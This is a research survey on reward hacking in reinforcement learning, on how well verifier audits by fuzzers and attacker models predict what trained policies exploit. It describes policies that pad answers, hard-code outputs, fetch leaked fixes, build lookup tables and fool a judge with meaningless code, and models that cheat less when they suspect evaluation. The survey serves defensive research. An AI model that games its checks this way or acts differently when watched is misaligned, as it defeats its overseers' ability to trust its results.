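Mutation is much cheaper per try than a language-model attack. Sonnet 4's attack on SWE-bench Verified cost $1.43 for 127 patches, or about a cent each. That is little for an audit of 50 tasks, but a million tries at that price would cost about $11,000, while a fuzzer can mutate a million short answers on an ordinary computer with no model fees. Language-model searches of large programs cost more. According to PC Gamer, the OpenBSD campaign took a thousand runs and just under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. VentureBeat adds that the often-quoted $50 is the price of the successful run alone, which no one could have picked out in advance.

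A fuzzer also generates the same inputs when given the same seeds and random numbers, so a developer can rerun an audit after every change to the verifier and attribute any difference to that change. Language-model attackers are less consistent than their totals suggest. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 tasks in its three runs, but 35 different tasks in all, so it may hack a task in one run that it failed to hack in the previous one. If the provider retires the model, nobody can repeat the audit.

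A fuzzer is good at testing every small variation in format that an attacker has no reason to try, such as Xin's changes to the spacing and punctuation of correct answers. An attacker may also miss that a verifier ignores part of its input. Rajan's mechanical corruption of correct scientific outputs exposed loose graders that the language-model attackers had failed to exploit.

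## Do audits before training predict what a policy will exploit?

An audit can show that a verifier has an error, but not that a policy would learn to exploit it during training. To test that, researchers have to audit a verifier, train a policy against it and compare the results. The two most thorough experiments of this kind used small models. One trained them on a real test suite with naturally occurring errors, and the other on an artificial task where a program can compute the true quality of every response.

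### Training on a leaky test suite

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang trained models on the same 250 MBPP problems under two rewards. One was for passing the original tests, and the other was for passing the much larger set generated by EvalPlus. Training under each reward used 400 GRPO steps and five random seeds. Zhang tested Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and registered the main predictions in advance.

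For the audit, each model wrote 16 programs per problem before training. A problem's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the generated tests, among those that pass the original tests. If ten of the 16 pass the original tests and four of those ten fail the generated tests, the leakiness is 0.4. Zhang then measured the same share among the programs that earned a reward during training.

The audit was good at predicting which problems would produce false positives. The rank correlation between a problem's leakiness and its share of false positives in training was 0.80 for the Qwen model, where 1 means an identical ordering, and 0.79 after Zhang controlled for difficulty. The correlation was 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama. In the Qwen runs, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives on the 77 problems the audit had flagged, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

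This prediction is easier than it sounds because the audit and the training measurement use the same problems and the same two test suites. The policy also changed little in training, gaining less than three points on held-out MBPP problems. Training could still have moved the false positives to problems that had looked clean in the audit, but it mostly did not. The clearest exceptions were problems that the untrained model seldom passed. On one of them, the audit found no false positives among four passing programs, but more than half of the programs rewarded in training were false positives. Finding none in four samples is consistent with a true rate as high as 60%.

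The audit also predicts disagreement between two test suites, which does not always mean the code is wrong. Zhang confirmed wrong code in 45% of the rewarded false positives from the DeepSeek runs, 63% from the Llama runs and 48% from the Qwen runs.

The audit was much less useful for predicting how much damage training on the original tests would do. On 292 held-out problems, Qwen models trained on the generated tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead of those trained on the original suite, with a 95% upper limit of 0.75 points. The losses were also not reliably concentrated on problems with leaky tests. On held-out problems of that kind, Qwen models trained on the original suite finished 1.60 points behind those trained on the generated tests, but the equivalent DeepSeek models finished 1.39 points ahead.

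### Selection or learned exploitation

Zhang interprets these results as selection, meaning that the weak tests reward mistakes the model already makes. Under learned exploitation, training would increase the share of rewarded programs that are wrong, and the policy might settle on one trick or write kinds of wrong programs that the untrained model never produced. For example, replacing the test function became a habit in the experiments by Wong and colleagues.

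Nothing similar happened in Zhang's experiments. In the Qwen runs, false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. On the problem that produced the most persistent false positives, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. Zhang also took new samples from the untrained models for 11 recurring errors, keeping only programs that passed the original tests and failed the generated ones. For 7 to 10 of these errors, depending on how Zhang combined the samples, the typical wrong output was at least as common in this set as after training.

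GRPO partly explains this, since it gives a correct program and a false positive in the same group the same advantage. But in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to wrong code. One likely reason this did not cause growth is that the wrong programs had little in common. Mishandling an empty list in one problem doesn't help a policy pass the next, whereas hard-coding the expected outputs can work on many problems.

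This would also explain why hard-coded answers, rather than the more common ordinary errors, took over in one of Deng and colleagues' environments. Their simulator estimates how much rewarding a hack on one problem increases hacking on others. The three problems with the largest estimated effect all produced shortcuts or hard-coded answers. However, the prompt asked for the most minimal code that would pass the examples, which encourages such answers.

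Zhang's experiment can't show what happens in production-scale training. A model with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters may be too weak to work out what a test suite overlooks, and a task that asks for one short function offers fewer opportunities for exploits than a long agent task. Four hundred steps may also be too few, so Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three runs per model under each reward. The share of groups in which only wrong programs passed did not rise significantly in any of the 12 runs. This is fairly strong evidence against a rise for DeepSeek, but the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points. The longer runs also reused the same 250 problems.

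### Persistent errors and random noise

The small loss in Zhang's runs may seem to confirm that training tolerates noisy rewards, but the errors in a test suite are not noise. Plesner and colleagues inverted the results for a whole group with probability *p*, and drew a new random decision each time a problem came up. Inverting a group's rewards reverses the sign of every advantage, so the expected advantage is

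(1 − *p*)*A* + *p*(−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*)*A*.

At *p* = 0.2, the expected update is 60% as strong as with clean rewards but still points in the right direction. Average scores were about two points lower at *p* = 0.3 and fell substantially at 0.4, where only a fifth of the signal remains.

In contrast, a test suite that accepts a particular wrong program accepts it every time. If that program is the only one of eight to pass, it gets a large positive advantage, and later encounters don't cancel the error. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled noise doesn't model such repeated errors. They came closer by replacing the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best validation score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. Each judge had only one run, and the judges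 differed in how often they erred as well as in which errors they made.

Egashira and colleagues define a systematic error as one that depends on the prompt and the response. Its rate can therefore change as the policy learns, while the rate of random noise stays fixed. They found that two measurements made before training, how often a phrase already appears and its conditional advantage, are better predictors of the effect of rewarding that phrase than the verifier's error rate is. The conditional advantage is the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would get from a perfect checker.

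Suppose two of four responses are correct, so that each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase that appears in one correct response and both wrong ones has a conditional advantage of (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33. In the arithmetic experiments, rewarding a phrase that was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage tended to make accuracy collapse. When the conditional advantage was positive, accuracy tended to level off below what training with a clean checker would have reached. Unlike Zhang's bugs, each phrase earned the reward on every problem, so a policy could exploit the whole task by learning to use one phrase.

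The choice of remedy depends on whether a run is expected to level off or collapse. Using a perfect checker for one step in ten mostly rescued runs that would otherwise have leveled off, but a run heading for collapse needed it every other step.

### An audit with an exact oracle

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, look for a better predictor than the error rate by measuring how often a verifier ranks a worse response above a better one. The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a software agent's request, such as one to send an email. Each request is described by ten features, including the user's role and the destination. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check every one and compute which features determined a decision.

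A set of features is a sufficient reason if their values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take, and it is minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee. An explanation's true score is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the share of one minimal reason that the explanation covers. The score is exact only for the features that a fixed program extracts from the text.

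The researchers then built seven degraded verifiers, each of which changes one part of this scoring. The "sufficiency" verifier, for example, checks only whether the cited features are enough to guarantee the decision. Late in training against this verifier, one response cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall 1, for a true score of 0.55, but the sufficiency verifier gave it 1.00.

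The audit computes two quantities from explanations whose true scores are known. Selection error is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. The signed gap is the average of the verifier's score minus the true score. A verifier with a positive gap is optimistic, and one with a negative gap is pessimistic. In this small example, the decision depends on three features, and the 0.70 is an invented value:

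| Explanation | True score | Sufficiency verifier | Verifier that checks only the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the three relevant features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cites two of the three | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Cites all three and five irrelevant ones | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sufficiency verifier correctly ranks the first explanation above the second, ties the first with the third, and wrongly ranks the third above the second. Its selection error is (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5, and its signed gap is (0 − 0.10 + 0.45)/3 = +0.12. The verifier that checks only the decision ties every pair, so its selection error is also 0.5, and its signed gap is +0.22. In the researchers' first audit, which used six kinds of explanation for each of 60 requests, the selection error was 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier and 0.504 for the decision-only verifier. Selection error therefore depends on which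 explanations the auditor includes, much as Ray's false-positive rates depended on the mix of mutations.

### Seven degraded verifiers in training

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier, starting from a true score of 0.731. The selection errors and gaps below come from a second audit, on requests drawn from the training rules. Where there are two final scores, they come from runs with different random seeds.

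| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Random errors in 5% of features | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors in 30% of features | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
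| Some features merged into groups | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| One access rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model extracts the features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score on held-out requests ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations, citing about 6.0 features per response at the start of training and about 7.5 at the end. The policies trained on the exact score ended with about four.

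The recall-only verifier and the verifier with 15% random errors show why the sign of the gap matters. Their selection errors are nearly identical and training against them ended at similar true scores, but the training runs failed in different ways. Training against the optimistic recall-only verifier led to padding, and citations rose from 6.1 to 7.4. Citations fell from 5.8 to 4.3 with the pessimistic noisy verifier, and the explanations became worse without any clear exploit.

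A policy won't necessarily exploit an optimistic verifier. Merging features into groups gave a slightly optimistic verifier that still ranked nearly all explanations correctly, and training against it did little harm. The verifier that checks only the decision is strongly optimistic, but almost every response stated the right decision and earned the same reward, so in 137 of 150 steps all advantages were zero and the policy didn't change. A short trial run would reveal this problem, but the audit alone would not.

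The audit could detect padding because the researchers had included padded explanations in it. An exploit that nobody thought of would not have affected the selection error. The policy already cited more features than it needed, so padding was easy for it to discover. The researchers ran the second audit after these training runs, so its agreement with the runs is a fit to known results rather than a prediction.

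### Which predictions replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues ran a stricter test by rewriting the training program in a different software framework and varying the model, its initial training and its numerical precision. They registered most of their predictions before the runs. They measured damage as the final true score after training with the exact reward minus that after training with the degraded verifier.

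The kinds of failure mostly replicated. Training against the sufficiency verifier caused damage in all ten new comparisons, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. Every policy trained this way cited more features than its control. As predicted, the recall-only verifier also encouraged padding, with damage of 0.122, while a missing rule or merged features did little harm. Optimistic verifiers again caused more damage than pessimistic ones for the same amount of ranking error reaching the updates. The estimated ratio was 3.2, compared with 2.3 in the original runs, but its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

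The size of the damage did not replicate. Damage from the sufficiency verifier averaged 0.218 in the original runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. From the original runs, the researchers had derived a formula that multiplies selection error by the share of steps that update the policy and by a constant for the sign of the gap. For the first new set of runs, the formula predicted damage of 0.311 for the sufficiency verifier, compared with an observed 0.084, and 0.389 for the decision-only verifier, compared with an observed 0.033. Even two runs that differed only in their random seed gave 0.019 and 0.094 for the decision-only verifier.

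The researchers tested several explanations for the difference in size, including the number of trainable parameters and the precision of the weights, and none accounted for it. The policy's starting ability did matter in one case, where longer initial training raised the damage to the weaker of the two models, Phi-3.5-mini, from 0.017 (indistinguishable from zero) to 0.087. A policy may have to be fairly good at a task before it can exploit the verifier, which would make results from weak models a poor guide to stronger ones.

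The researchers also converted 14 public rule sets into the same form, and the audit gave similar readings on them. But the task was so easy that even the exact reward produced no update in 85 of 150 steps, and none of the damage was distinguishable from zero.

### Estimating the probability of an unseen exploit

These audits examine errors that are common enough to sample. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used importance sampling to try to estimate the probability of exploits too rare to observe. The method draws samples from a distribution where the rare event is more common, then gives each one a smaller weight to correct for the change.

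EleutherAI made a copy of the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20b and fine-tuned it on exploitative solutions to programming problems, without any reasoning. When this "donor" later reasoned about a problem, its reasoning often led towards an exploit. The researchers took the first few words of that reasoning, had the model under study continue from them, and checked whether the result was an exploit. Each exploit then counted as

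(probability that the studied model writes this opening) / (probability that the donor writes it),

and the estimate is the average over all attempts, with failures counting as zero.

Suppose the donor starts with a certain opening once in ten attempts and the studied model once in a million. Each exploit that follows this opening gets a weight of 10⁻⁵. If 100 attempts produce five exploits, all following this opening, the estimated exploit rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵/100, or one in two million. At that rate, it would take about two million ordinary samples on average to observe one such exploit.

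The estimates were poor when exploits were rare. EleutherAI compared them with ordinary sampling at several checkpoints while fine-tuning the studied model on other exploits:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

A few heavily weighted samples can distort the average enough to produce the impossible 140%. At the first checkpoint, the estimate would imply almost no chance of an exploit in 204,800 responses, while the measured rate would imply about 59 exploits. The measured rate is also uncertain because it comes from very few exploits in about 10,000 attempts.

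The method is unbiased in theory, but it usually gives an underestimate if the donor seldom writes the openings that most often lead to exploits. EleutherAI's donor reasoned openly about cheating, but at checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the studied model's own exploits came from reasoning without words such as "cheat" or "bypass", and the early exploits looked accidental. A low estimate therefore can't show that a training run is safe.

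The slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints was more useful. In six of 16 cases, a kind of exploit later exceeded 10% of responses, and the slope perfectly separated these six from the other ten. But eight of those ten came from a control model trained on ordinary coding and mathematics, which made them easy to tell apart. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, and the slope can't be measured until training has started.

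### Why damage is harder to predict than location

The damage a verifier error causes depends partly on the policy, which an audit of the verifier alone doesn't measure. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-32B learned from examples of some exploits and then faced others they had not seen. When told to look for exploits, both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. An audit that tested the models only with the instruction would have rated them about equally dangerous.

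Smaller Qwen 3 models also learned to hack very slowly under reinforcement learning unless their prompts told them to hack, even though the problems had exploitable verifiers and hints about how to exploit them. Many apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution whose bugs weak tests missed, much like Zhang's false positives.

The location of errors depends less on the model. In Zhang's experiment, leakiness scores from different model families correlated at 0.69 to 0.75, so an audit with one model was informative about the others. The errors were also concentrated, with 18 of the 250 problems accounting for about half of the rewarded false positives, though some of those came from faults in the generated tests. A developer can use such an audit to decide which tests to check and repair first, and can often anticipate the kind of exploit a policy will find if the audit includes examples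 of it. A low score is much weaker evidence that the verifier can safely be left unrepaired.

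## What did policies still find after their environments had been screened?

Developers of large models now audit environments both before and during training. Their reports show what policies still found in environments already searched by other means. These training runs were far larger than the small-model experiments, but they had no control groups.

### Screening until the attacker finds nothing

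*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi trained two models, with 310 billion and 1.02 trillion parameters. Each training step used 16 responses to each of 1,568 prompts, or about 25,000 attempts. In early experiments on repairing software, the policy often looked up the published fix instead of working it out, for example by installing a newer release of the package it was supposed to repair. Xiaomi therefore removed build logs, leftover patches and later versions of the code from the environments, and restricted network access.

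An attacker, which Xiaomi calls a hack agent, then searched the cleaned environments. It started from exploits seen in the early experiments and also looked for new ones. It found many that had not come up in training and that the cleanup had missed. Xiaomi fixed these and ran the attacker again. Repeated runs exposed further weaknesses, and Xiaomi kept fixing them until the attacker failed in every environment.

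Finding no exploits during screening is weak evidence that a different attacker, or the same one with more attempts, would also find none. Xiaomi acknowledges that a changing policy "may discover shortcuts that were not found during adversarial screening", and it regularly audited the policy's work during training.

On most programming tasks, a language-model grader also compared the attempts at each problem. If it confirmed that an attempt relied on an external or leaked answer, it set the reward to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training for both models.

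At 25,000 attempts per step, 2% would still be 500 hacks. The penalty kept the policy from benefiting from hacks the grader caught, so the figure doesn't measure how far those hacks would have spread without the penalty. The figure also leaves out hacks the grader failed to confirm, and probably ordinary wrong programs that passed weak tests, since those don't depend on a leaked answer.

### Fixing environments during the run

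Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, relied more on the policy itself. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of up to nine agents in 147 environments. They audited the environments before launch but write that the real test came during training. They merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

Every one to three days, they examined 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. They searched the records for suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files, and for reference answers in the feedback. They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant a constant answer was earning credit. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the submitted work and checked what it did.

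Many of the 305 fixes were for problems other than exploits. For example, technical failures ended sessions early in 49 environments, and 34 environments had broken tasks or graded work incorrectly. The table lists the six classes of reward hack. Its last column is an inference about the simplest search that could have exposed each class before training, since the researchers did not run these searches for comparison.

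| Class | Environments fixed | Example | Simplest adequate search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference leakage | 60 | Feedback on a failed attempt named the hidden tests | Fuzzer that also scans the feedback |
| Constant-answer floors | 16 | Reporting an error on every input earned most of the score | Fuzzer |
| Reward design | 11 | Reward grew with the number of tool calls | Fuzzer that varies simple action sequences |
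| Delegation | 15 | A server supposedly written in Rust ran a Python server | Attacker |
| Recoverable solutions | 14 | The official fix was still in the repository's history | Attacker |
| Lookup tables | 2 | A program stored the answers to public tests | Attacker, or the trained policy for one that defeated a repair |

The three classes that a fuzzer can reach make up 87 of the 118 entries. An environment appears in every class for which it needed a fix, so some environments have more than one entry.

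### Which exploits needed a trained policy?

A very simple fuzzer that submits empty outputs, constants and copies of the input could have found the rewards for trivial answers early on. In one environment, the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format. Printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that score. In a chemistry environment, the task was to propose ingredients for making a given molecule. Submitting the molecule itself scored 0.67, while honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

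Detecting reference leakage would require a different oracle, because the error is in the environment's feedback. The fuzzer could submit any wrong answer and search the feedback for text from the reference solution. Developers already have that solution, so the check would need little extra work.

Delegation and recoverable solutions are exploits that consist of actions, so a language-model attacker is better suited to finding them. Fixing one often led the policy to use another. After the researchers removed later versions of the code from a set of repair tasks called OpenSWE, the policy downloaded the original code or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions in one audit. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Rerunning the attacker after every cleanup, as Xiaomi does, is a sensible response.

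The best candidate for an exploit that took a trained policy to find is a lookup table submitted in an environment that asked for a C compiler. To catch stored answers, the environment graded each submission again on copies of the test programs with renamed variables and different spacing. One agent built a table that ignored names and spacing, so it matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest submission scored 289. When the researchers tried deeper alterations, such as rewriting constants and adding redundant parentheses, the table failed on 98.6% of programs.

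A generic fuzzer is unlikely to produce a table so closely fitted to one defense, but a capable attacker that could read the grading code might have. Although the policy found the exploit first, this doesn't show that only a policy could have found it.

Some faults depended on how many agents were running or which model they used. In 24 environments, problems arose when several agents used the same files or graders at once, and an audit with a single attacker might never have triggered them. In a cricket-betting environment, the agents won 61.8% of their bets, compared with the 57.5% that market odds implied, probably because the model remembered some results from its earlier training. An attacker built on another model might remember different matches.

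Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor" because many classes of problem turned up in training sessions before anyone found them in code review. This compares the policy with people reading code, and they don't report running a fuzzer or a dedicated attacker before launch. The policy also had far more attempts than any reviewer could make.

Their audit also covered 2,698 MiMo programming tasks, and in 519 of them (19%) the solution was still in the repository. Xiaomi's cleanup was meant to remove this kind of leak, but neither company states whether these tasks had been through the hack-agent screening. These leaks therefore don't prove that the screening failed, but they are a reason to recheck published environments before using them.

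### An unanticipated exploit of a language-model check

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that a policy learned against a partly rule-based verifier. Agents work in a simulated phone with email, messages and a calendar. The verifier compares every action that changes something with a correct sequence that people wrote in advance. Some details, such as which email the agent replied to, have to match exactly. For free text, a language model judges whether the agent's version is equivalent to the correct one.

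Froger and colleagues tested this verifier by perturbation, much as Xin tested answer matchers. They altered correct sequences in ways that should either preserve or destroy correctness. They found the tests useful for quick development but warn that the tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and that the altered sequences may not resemble what an agent would do.

When the researchers trained a policy against the first version of the verifier, it found an exploit they had not anticipated. In search tasks, the verifier examines only the final message to the user, so the verdict depends heavily on the language model. The policy learned to fill this message with increasingly complex code that contained no answer, and the language model accepted it. The researchers then added a check on the message's style that works the same way for every task. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit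 and prevented further reward hacking.

The policy may have found an exploit that a fuzzer had missed, but the order of events is uncertain. The exploit came before the repair, but Froger and colleagues don't say whether the perturbation tests came before the exploit, so the tests may have missed it or may not have existed yet. Either way, they would have caught it only if someone had thought to include messages of meaningless code. A search like AdvJudge-Zero might have done better, since it looks for text that contains no answer but that a judge still accepts, though its strings of up to seven tokens were much shorter than these messages.

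High accuracy in ordinary tests is weak evidence that a verifier can't be exploited this way. The verifier agreed with the labels on 98% of 450 hand-labeled trajectories, and 99% of the trajectories it accepted were correct. But those trajectories came from models running the benchmark, not from a policy trained against the verifier.

### Exploitation that grows during training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how exploitation changes over a training run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. A verifier checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged satisfied. They used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models formed a reference panel that took no part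 in training.

Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly accepted criteria).

If the policy gains ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel models reject four of them, the rate is 40%. Before training, the researchers had also compared each verifier with the panel's majority on the untrained model's answers:

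| Verifier and subject | False positives before training, as a share of all judgments | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The audit before training therefore ranked the four combinations correctly, but it could not have shown that exploitation would grow under one verifier and stay level under the other. It could probably have shown what form the exploitation would take. The verifiers' errors were mostly in accepting answers that met only part of a requirement, left the required point unstated, or matched it too loosely. The proportions of these errors hardly changed during training or differed between verifiers, so the policy seems to have triggered existing kinds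 of error more often rather than finding new ones.

The exploitation rate can also rise because the policy stops making real improvements, which leaves fewer correct gains in the denominator. But scores on HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, suggest that the policy trained with the weak verifier did get worse. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving to the end.

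Even with a better verifier, judges preferred the trained model's answers only when they used the rubric, and judges without it preferred the original model's. Training mostly improved completeness, while factual correctness and conciseness declined. A fuzzer that used the rubric as its oracle would miss this problem because the answers satisfied the rubric's criteria.

### The missing unscreened run

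None of these projects trained a second copy of the policy on the same environments without the screening. Exploits that the screening prevented therefore don't appear in the training records. The policy can only find exploits that the screening missed, which makes it look better than the screening at finding them. Comparisons of language models with fuzzers on heavily fuzzed software have the same bias.

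Suppose an environment has 100 exploits, screening removes 90, and the policy later finds five of the remaining ten. The published training record would show those five failures of screening, but not how many of the 90 removed exploits the policy would have found without it. If the policy would have found 60, screening prevented most of the exploits it would otherwise have found. If it would have found none, screening removed only exploits that this policy could not reach.

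Zhang's comparison of original and expanded test suites is the closest to such a control, but it used small models and short programs. *MiMo-V2.6* reports a paired experiment that trained its smaller model with and without the grader that compares attempts. Both runs used only code tasks, with batches of 128, so a similar pair could test screening without repeating that model's full run, which cost $0.9 million. Alternatively, a developer could restore the known leaks in a random half of the tasks within a single run. This would probably understate the benefit of screening, because a habit learned on the leaky tasks could spread to the clean ones.

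### Do models that cheat less make verifiers safer?

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their rivals. The summary line of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) was "The end of reward hacking?" Their figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures how often each model cheats. The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

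In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 13 models attempted the same suite of tasks, and their exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Because the tasks were the same, the low rates can't be due to sounder verifiers. These rates measure propensity, which is how often a model takes a shortcut when one is available, rather than exploitability, which is whether the verifier would reward the shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, which contains planted exploits, also measures propensity.

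A model's propensity to cheat can also change with the wording of a prompt. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed task from Terminal-Bench 4.0. peralice calls these results, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative.

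A policy that rarely cheats can still learn to cheat more often. If it cheated in 0.8% of its attempts, a run the size of Xiaomi's would produce about 200 hacks per step, and reinforcement could raise that number if the verifier rewarded them. Errors in an environment are also harder to find when the policy rarely exploits them. General Reasoning found many errors because its agents exploited them, so the same audits of a better-behaved model would probably reveal fewer and leave the rest for the next policy.

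## Does code coverage measure how well a verifier has been searched?

If a search finds no exploits, either the verifier has none or the search missed them. Software engineers face the same doubt about their test suites, and they usually check code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute. Low coverage of a verifier is a useful warning that the search left parts of it untested, but high coverage is weak evidence that the search was thorough, because many verifier errors are missing checks, which have no code to execute.

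### Lines, branches and edges

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that at least one test runs. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce, so full coverage of an "if" needs one test that makes its condition true and another that makes it false. For example, if an answer ends with a full stop, a checker might remove it. Testing the checker on "7." runs every line but leaves the branch for answers without a full stop untested. Edge coverage counts jumps between blocks of code, so it can distinguish two inputs that run the same blocks by different routes. AFL and its successors use a form of edge coverage to decide which mutated inputs to keep.

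Coverage guides fuzzers well because a test can't reveal a bug in code that it never runs. But a test that runs the faulty code reveals the bug only if the input makes the code compute something wrong and the tester has a way to notice. The FFmpeg flaw described earlier went undetected through five million executions of the faulty line.

### A wrong answer that runs no new code

The checker below is for a problem whose answer is 7. It gives the reward if the first number in the response is 7, which is the mistake in Ray's loose math verifier.

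```python
def check(response):
    match = re.search(r"\d+", response)
    if match is None:
        return 0
    if int(match.group()) == 7:
        return 1
    return 0
```

Together, three responses execute every line and branch of the verifier. "none" contains no number, so the verifier stops at the first "return 0"; "7" earns the reward; and "8" reaches the last line. All three verdicts are correct, so a developer who relied on coverage would stop testing with 100% coverage and no known errors.

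The response "7 was my first guess; the answer is 8" also earns the reward. It takes the same path through the checker as "7", so a coverage-guided fuzzer that generates it will discard it. The fuzzer could still report the error if it ran an oracle on every accepted response, including those it discards, but coverage feedback would not have guided the search to this response.

Repairing the checker adds the missing branch. If the developer adds a rule that rejects any response whose first and last numbers differ, such a response executes new code, so the fuzzer keeps it. A fuzzer that compares a loose verifier with a strict one could therefore take its coverage feedback from the strict one, though this helps only with checks that someone has already thought to write.

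An existing check can also contain an error that full coverage doesn't reveal. For example, the checker Xin tested accepted off-by-one errors in large answers. If the correct answer is 100, it correctly accepts "100.0" and rejects "101". Those two responses produce both outcomes of its numerical comparison, so they fully cover it without testing a large answer.

### Which verifier errors coverage can expose

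Coverage is most useful for the parts of a verifier that handle unusual input. A math checker may have separate code for percentages, mixed fractions or numbers written as words. If the percentage code divides by 10 instead of 100, an audit that uses only whole numbers will miss the bug, but a coverage report will list those lines as untested. An audit that submits only fast programs never runs the code that handles timeouts, where a careless default could give the reward. Coverage feedback also suits parsers and normalisers because they usually check their input in stages.

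Many common errors are not of this kind. Ray lists eleven kinds of bug in short verifiers, and probably only two have code of their own: accepting printed output in place of a returned value, and pulling a JSON object out of the surrounding text. Most of the others are omissions, such as ignoring extra fields or running only the visible tests. A missing timeout is an omission too, but a fuzzer can detect it without coverage because the verifier hangs. (Ray also reports a figure called coverage, but it is the share of responses that a validator could parse, which was zero for jsonschema.)

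Code coverage doesn't help when the code correctly implements the wrong requirement. In the logic benchmark that models could pass by listing labels, tests could execute all of the checker's code without exposing the problem, because the mistake was the decision to check only labels. Coverage also doesn't help with a language-model judge, whose errors are in its parameters.

### Coverage and fault detection in ordinary software

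Researchers have long disagreed about whether test suites with higher coverage find more faults. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) generated 31,000 test suites for five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They built each suite by randomly selecting from the tests that the program's developers had written, and made 1,000 suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on).

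They judged the suites by mutation testing. A tool makes thousands of copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition. A suite "kills" a copy if at least one test fails on it. The changed copies are called mutants, a term that fuzzing uses for changed inputs.

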